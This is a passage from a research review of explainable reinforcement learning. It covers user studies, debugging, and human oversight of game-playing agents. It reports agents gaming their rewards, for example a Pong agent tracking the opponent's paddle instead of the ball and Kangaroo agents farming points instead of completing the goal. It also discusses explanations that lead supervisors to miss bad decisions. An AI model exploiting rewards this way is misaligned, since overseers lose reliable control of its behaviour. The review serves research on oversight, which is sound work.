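| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

Self-rated understanding was a poor guide to accuracy. People felt they understood the agent almost as well from a description of its next action as from the video, but with the description they identified the goal about half as often. The forecast of rewards had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on the next action, they were right 21% of the time. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only for the video.

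Accuracy also varied widely between goals. With the reward forecast, people recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, because it was the only one with negative rewards. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People evidently saw a pattern in what the network responded to, but linked it to the wrong goal.

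The best explanation in Towers and colleagues' study was a recording of the agent playing. In the first StarCraft II study, by contrast, the group without explanations received video. Towers and colleagues had no group that saw the game without an explanation, so chance is the only baseline. Some participants also said the task or the explanations confused them. Still, the study shows that a static explanation should have to outperform a well-chosen clip.

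Nobody has run this test on causal graphs, and many of the graphs in the six systems would be unsuitable for it. A graph of the game's rules would be the same for all four agents, because ghosts take lives and pills make ghosts edible whichever agent is playing. A useful graph would need arrows into the agent's choice of action, so that it could show, for instance, that a nearby ghost makes one agent turn away and another move closer.

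### Finding a fault

Diagnosis can be easy when the fault is simple and the explanation draws attention to it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues with a *Space Invaders* agent that couldn't see its own ship. With counterfactual images, which show how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently, the share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, point out that this was a fairly easy test because the images often changed other objects but never the ship, so a viewer only had to notice which object the agent ignored.

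*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder kind of diagnosis. The agents followed fictional coffee recipes, with ingredients such as lava, in a kitchen that never changed during training. The researchers then removed, moved or obstructed an object, and the agents failed. To explain a failure, the researchers used a "reverse world model", which predicts the earlier situation from the later one and the action that led to it. The model generated a picture of what the kitchen should have looked like for the agent to take the right action.

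The 70 participants watched each failure and saw four snapshots from it. Those in the explanation group also saw the generated picture beside each snapshot. Everyone then identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

| What changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
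|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

All four gains were large and statistically significant. People given the explanations also reported less effort and were no slower, averaging 3.55 minutes per failure compared with 3.68 in the other group.

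However, the setting favoured the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents on a single layout, so the picture of what an agent expected closely resembled the original kitchen. Participants could compare it with the changed kitchen and spot the difference. This is a legitimate way to find a misplaced object, but it would help less if the agent had learned a bad habit in an unchanged kitchen. The researchers also suggest that users could correct an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but the study tested only diagnosis.

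Huber and colleagues tested whether understanding an agent helps people choose between agents. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and asked participants which objects mattered most to each one. People who saw the researchers' counterfactual images averaged 1.65 correct answers out of 3, compared with 0.8 for people who saw only the original screens (p = 0.001). The images made no significant difference when participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer.

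The researchers think this is because choosing an agent also takes knowledge of the game. People often assume an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts. Someone can therefore correctly understand what an agent is trying to do and still choose the wrong one for the job.

The gain in understanding is less certain than it looks from its p-value. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the group shown counterfactual images and none from the group without them. Participants could be excluded for never looking at a counterfactual, a rule that could only affect the group that had them, so those who remained in that group may have been more attentive. The images were also often wrong, changing the agent's action to the intended one in only 46% to 59% of cases. People could learn something about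 the agents from these unreliable explanations, but they were no more satisfied than people who had none.

### Finding and repairing a fault in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest example of an explanation leading to a repair. Its agents convert the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations between them, such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree. The tree is the policy, so reading it shows what the agent actually does.

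In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The researchers followed one decision through the tree and found that the agent was comparing the positions of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, and the correlation between the positions of that paddle and the ball is above 99%. The agent had learned to use the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball, much as the pump agent uses the warning light.

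To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of their own agents and of ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the agent's inputs, and the resulting agents could play both versions. Saliency maps had not revealed this problem in the deep networks, since the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked like a sensible basis for playing Pong.

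In another game, *Kangaroo*, the agent is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tended to stay there. An extra reward for approaching the baby led the agent to complete the level.

In these cases, the researchers used an explanation to find and repair a fault in an agent, and in the Pong case they also ran an experiment to confirm the diagnosis. But they were repairing their own system in games they knew well, and they didn't test whether other people could do the same. Their success also depended on seeing the conditions under which the agent acts. A causal graph of the game would have an arrow from the ball to the opponent's paddle, which explains why the shortcut works, but it wouldn't show that the agent was using the shortcut. Even a graph with arrows into the agent's action might have an arrow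 from the wrong variable, because the ball and the paddle move together so closely.

### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Rachum and colleagues note that all the debugging measures proposed by Gyevnar and Towers are forms of prediction. They propose testing whether an explanation helps someone fix a broken agent, and scoring the result as

repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_sound − P_broken)

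where each P is an agent's performance, and scores below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1. Suppose the broken agent scores 20 points, a sound one scores 100, and the repair raises the broken agent to 68. The repair score is 48/80 = 0.6. If the same developer would have reached 0.5 without an explanation, the explanation gets credit for only 0.1.

One of the planned faults is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. With this fault, the agent values a 10-point treasure five steps away at about 0.02 points and a 1-point treasure one step away at 0.3, so it prefers the closer one. This would be difficult for MeanRESP to diagnose because its graph treats the discount factor as background, which means it can't be identified as a cause. The fault also leaves the rules of the game unchanged, so it wouldn't appear in an accurate graph of those rules.

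In the proposed test, the developer is a language-model coding agent that can read the code, query the explanation method repeatedly and retrain the broken agent. Using a coding agent instead of a person makes it practical to repeat the test many times, but the results might not apply to people. The methods to be tested include AXIS but none of the causal-graph systems. The paper has no results yet.

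Rachum and colleagues expect at least one explanation method to make repairs worse in some case, by reporting a true symptom that didn't cause the failure. The developer would then work on the wrong problem. They also warn against assuming that a tool people can question repeatedly is always better. In a study of one such tool, ASQ-IT, people who watched a fixed selection of clips made more correct first guesses about an agent than people who used the tool. ASQ-IT had an advantage only once people began checking their guesses.

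Some researchers have moved beyond diagnosing agents to repairing them. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which non-experts used interactive explanations to patch a *Super Mario Bros* agent step by step. They also cite LEGIBLE, a method that raised a simulated driver's total reward by up to 273% without retraining. Neither study compared several explanation methods on the same faults. *DiLLS* (2026), a tool for diagnosing teams of language-model agents, was tested by having users find failures and suggest improvements, but they didn't try the improvements because it would have taken too long.

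### Costs to the agent and to the people

An explanation can reduce performance by making the agent worse or by distracting the people who work with it. The available evidence shows little harm to the agent. Five of the six systems explain an agent without changing it, so they can't lower its score. The sixth, the causal world model, is part of training and had little or no effect on scores in small tasks.

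Delfosse and colleagues changed the agent much more, by making it choose actions through a readable tree. Their agents did at least as well as deep networks on all nine Atari games tested and better on five. But part of this performance came from human guidance, which included extra rewards in some games. In *Skiing*, their agents reached human scores with guidance but, like the deep networks, did worse than random play without it.

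It is harder to rule out that explanations burden people. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people cooked with an agent in the game *Overcooked*. One part of the agent chose a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another carried it out. The explanations announced the chosen subtask in text or speech. Announcing every choice had overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers limited the messages to moments that mattered for coordination and left at least six seconds between them.

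Teams scored 125.0 on average without explanations and 114.2 with them (p = 0.136). The published figures imply a 95% interval for the effect of explanations from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 3. The study was too small to establish that explanations hurt, but it gives little evidence that they help.

People who heard the explanations improved by 11.2 points per session, compared with 8.0 for those who got text and 5.4 for those who got no explanation. These differences weren't significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster. But if all the groups ended at about the same level, the groups that improved faster also started lower, so they may have been recovering from an early distraction.

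The longer version of the study links the lower scores to an earlier finding by Paleja and colleagues that explanations can make experts perform worse. Most participants were experienced gamers, who may have quickly worked out how to pass ingredients across the middle counter and then learned nothing new from the messages. The agent also sometimes changed its subtask partway through, so an accurate announcement could become wrong a few seconds after it was made. A causal explanation that relies on the agent's future actions could become wrong in the same way.

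*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) similarly found that when an agent shared its beliefs about its teammates' goals, people felt better about the collaboration, but the team didn't perform better. These were all fast tasks, where reading a message takes attention away from acting. An engineer examining a failed agent has more time, and using explanations didn't slow down the participants in the coffee study.

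### Better oversight or misplaced trust

Causal explanations in particular should help with oversight, because a repair is an intervention and a correct causal graph predicts the results of interventions. For example, knowing that workers bring in money suggests what to change if an agent is short of money, whereas a score for the importance of workers doesn't give the direction of the effect. The distal explanations helped most when people had to choose an action of their own. Zhang and colleagues plan to let experts edit CausalXRL's graphs and simulate how the policy would change. This would bring the system closer to a tool for intervening, but editing a surrogate doesn't change the agent, so someone would still have to test the predicted change on the agent itself.

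A coherent causal story can make a bad agent seem reasonable. Suppose an expert drew an action influence model for *Kangaroo* in which punching leads to fewer monkeys, then to a clear path, and then to rescuing the baby. The system would explain that the agent punches monkeys to rescue the baby. Every arrow could be correct even though the agent is punching for points and will not climb to the baby. Someone who watched it punch monkeys for several minutes without an explanation might be more suspicious.

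In the coffee study, people who saw explanations reported significantly more trust (p ≈ 0.034), although the agents had failed in all four scenarios. Singh and colleagues describe this as greater trust in the agent and count it as a success, but an explanation of why an agent fails should arguably make people trust that agent less in similar situations. The increase may be harmless if people were trusting the error reports rather than the agent, and one survey question did ask about "the tool".

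*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured how trust affects decisions in tasks where people received advice from an AI system. As trust rose, over-reliance, or following bad advice, increased (correlations from 0.50 to 0.78), and under-reliance, or rejecting good advice, decreased (−0.74 to −0.90). Raising everyone's trust would therefore probably reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. The study wasn't about reinforcement learning agents, but people who supervise them can make the same two kinds of mistake.

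A single accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 of an agent's decisions, 10 of them bad, and reassuring explanations make the supervisor less likely to step in.

| | Bad decisions stopped | Good decisions interrupted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 6 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 78 of 100 |
| With explanations | 3 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 89 of 100 |

The supervisor is right more often with explanations but misses seven bad decisions instead of four. If a missed bad decision does 20 times as much harm as a needless interruption, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 98 needless interruptions to 144.

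Researchers need both good and bad agents to test whether people trust the right ones. *ReShap* (2026) includes a "trust calibration" task in which people watch clips of an original policy and an interpretable one, then rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. These ratings show which policy people prefer, but they are evidence of calibration only when compared with how reliable each policy is.

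The most encouraging evidence comes from *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which found that explanations comparing an agent's behaviour before and after a policy change helped people avoid trusting an agent that had become worse. The explanations also helped people get better results when working with the agents. There was a trade-off between people's satisfaction with the explanations and the quality of their decisions, so a designer who chose by satisfaction ratings could have picked the less useful kind. Global causal graphs of an agent before and after retraining could support similar comparisons, provided that developers first checked how much the arrows change when the agent stays the same.
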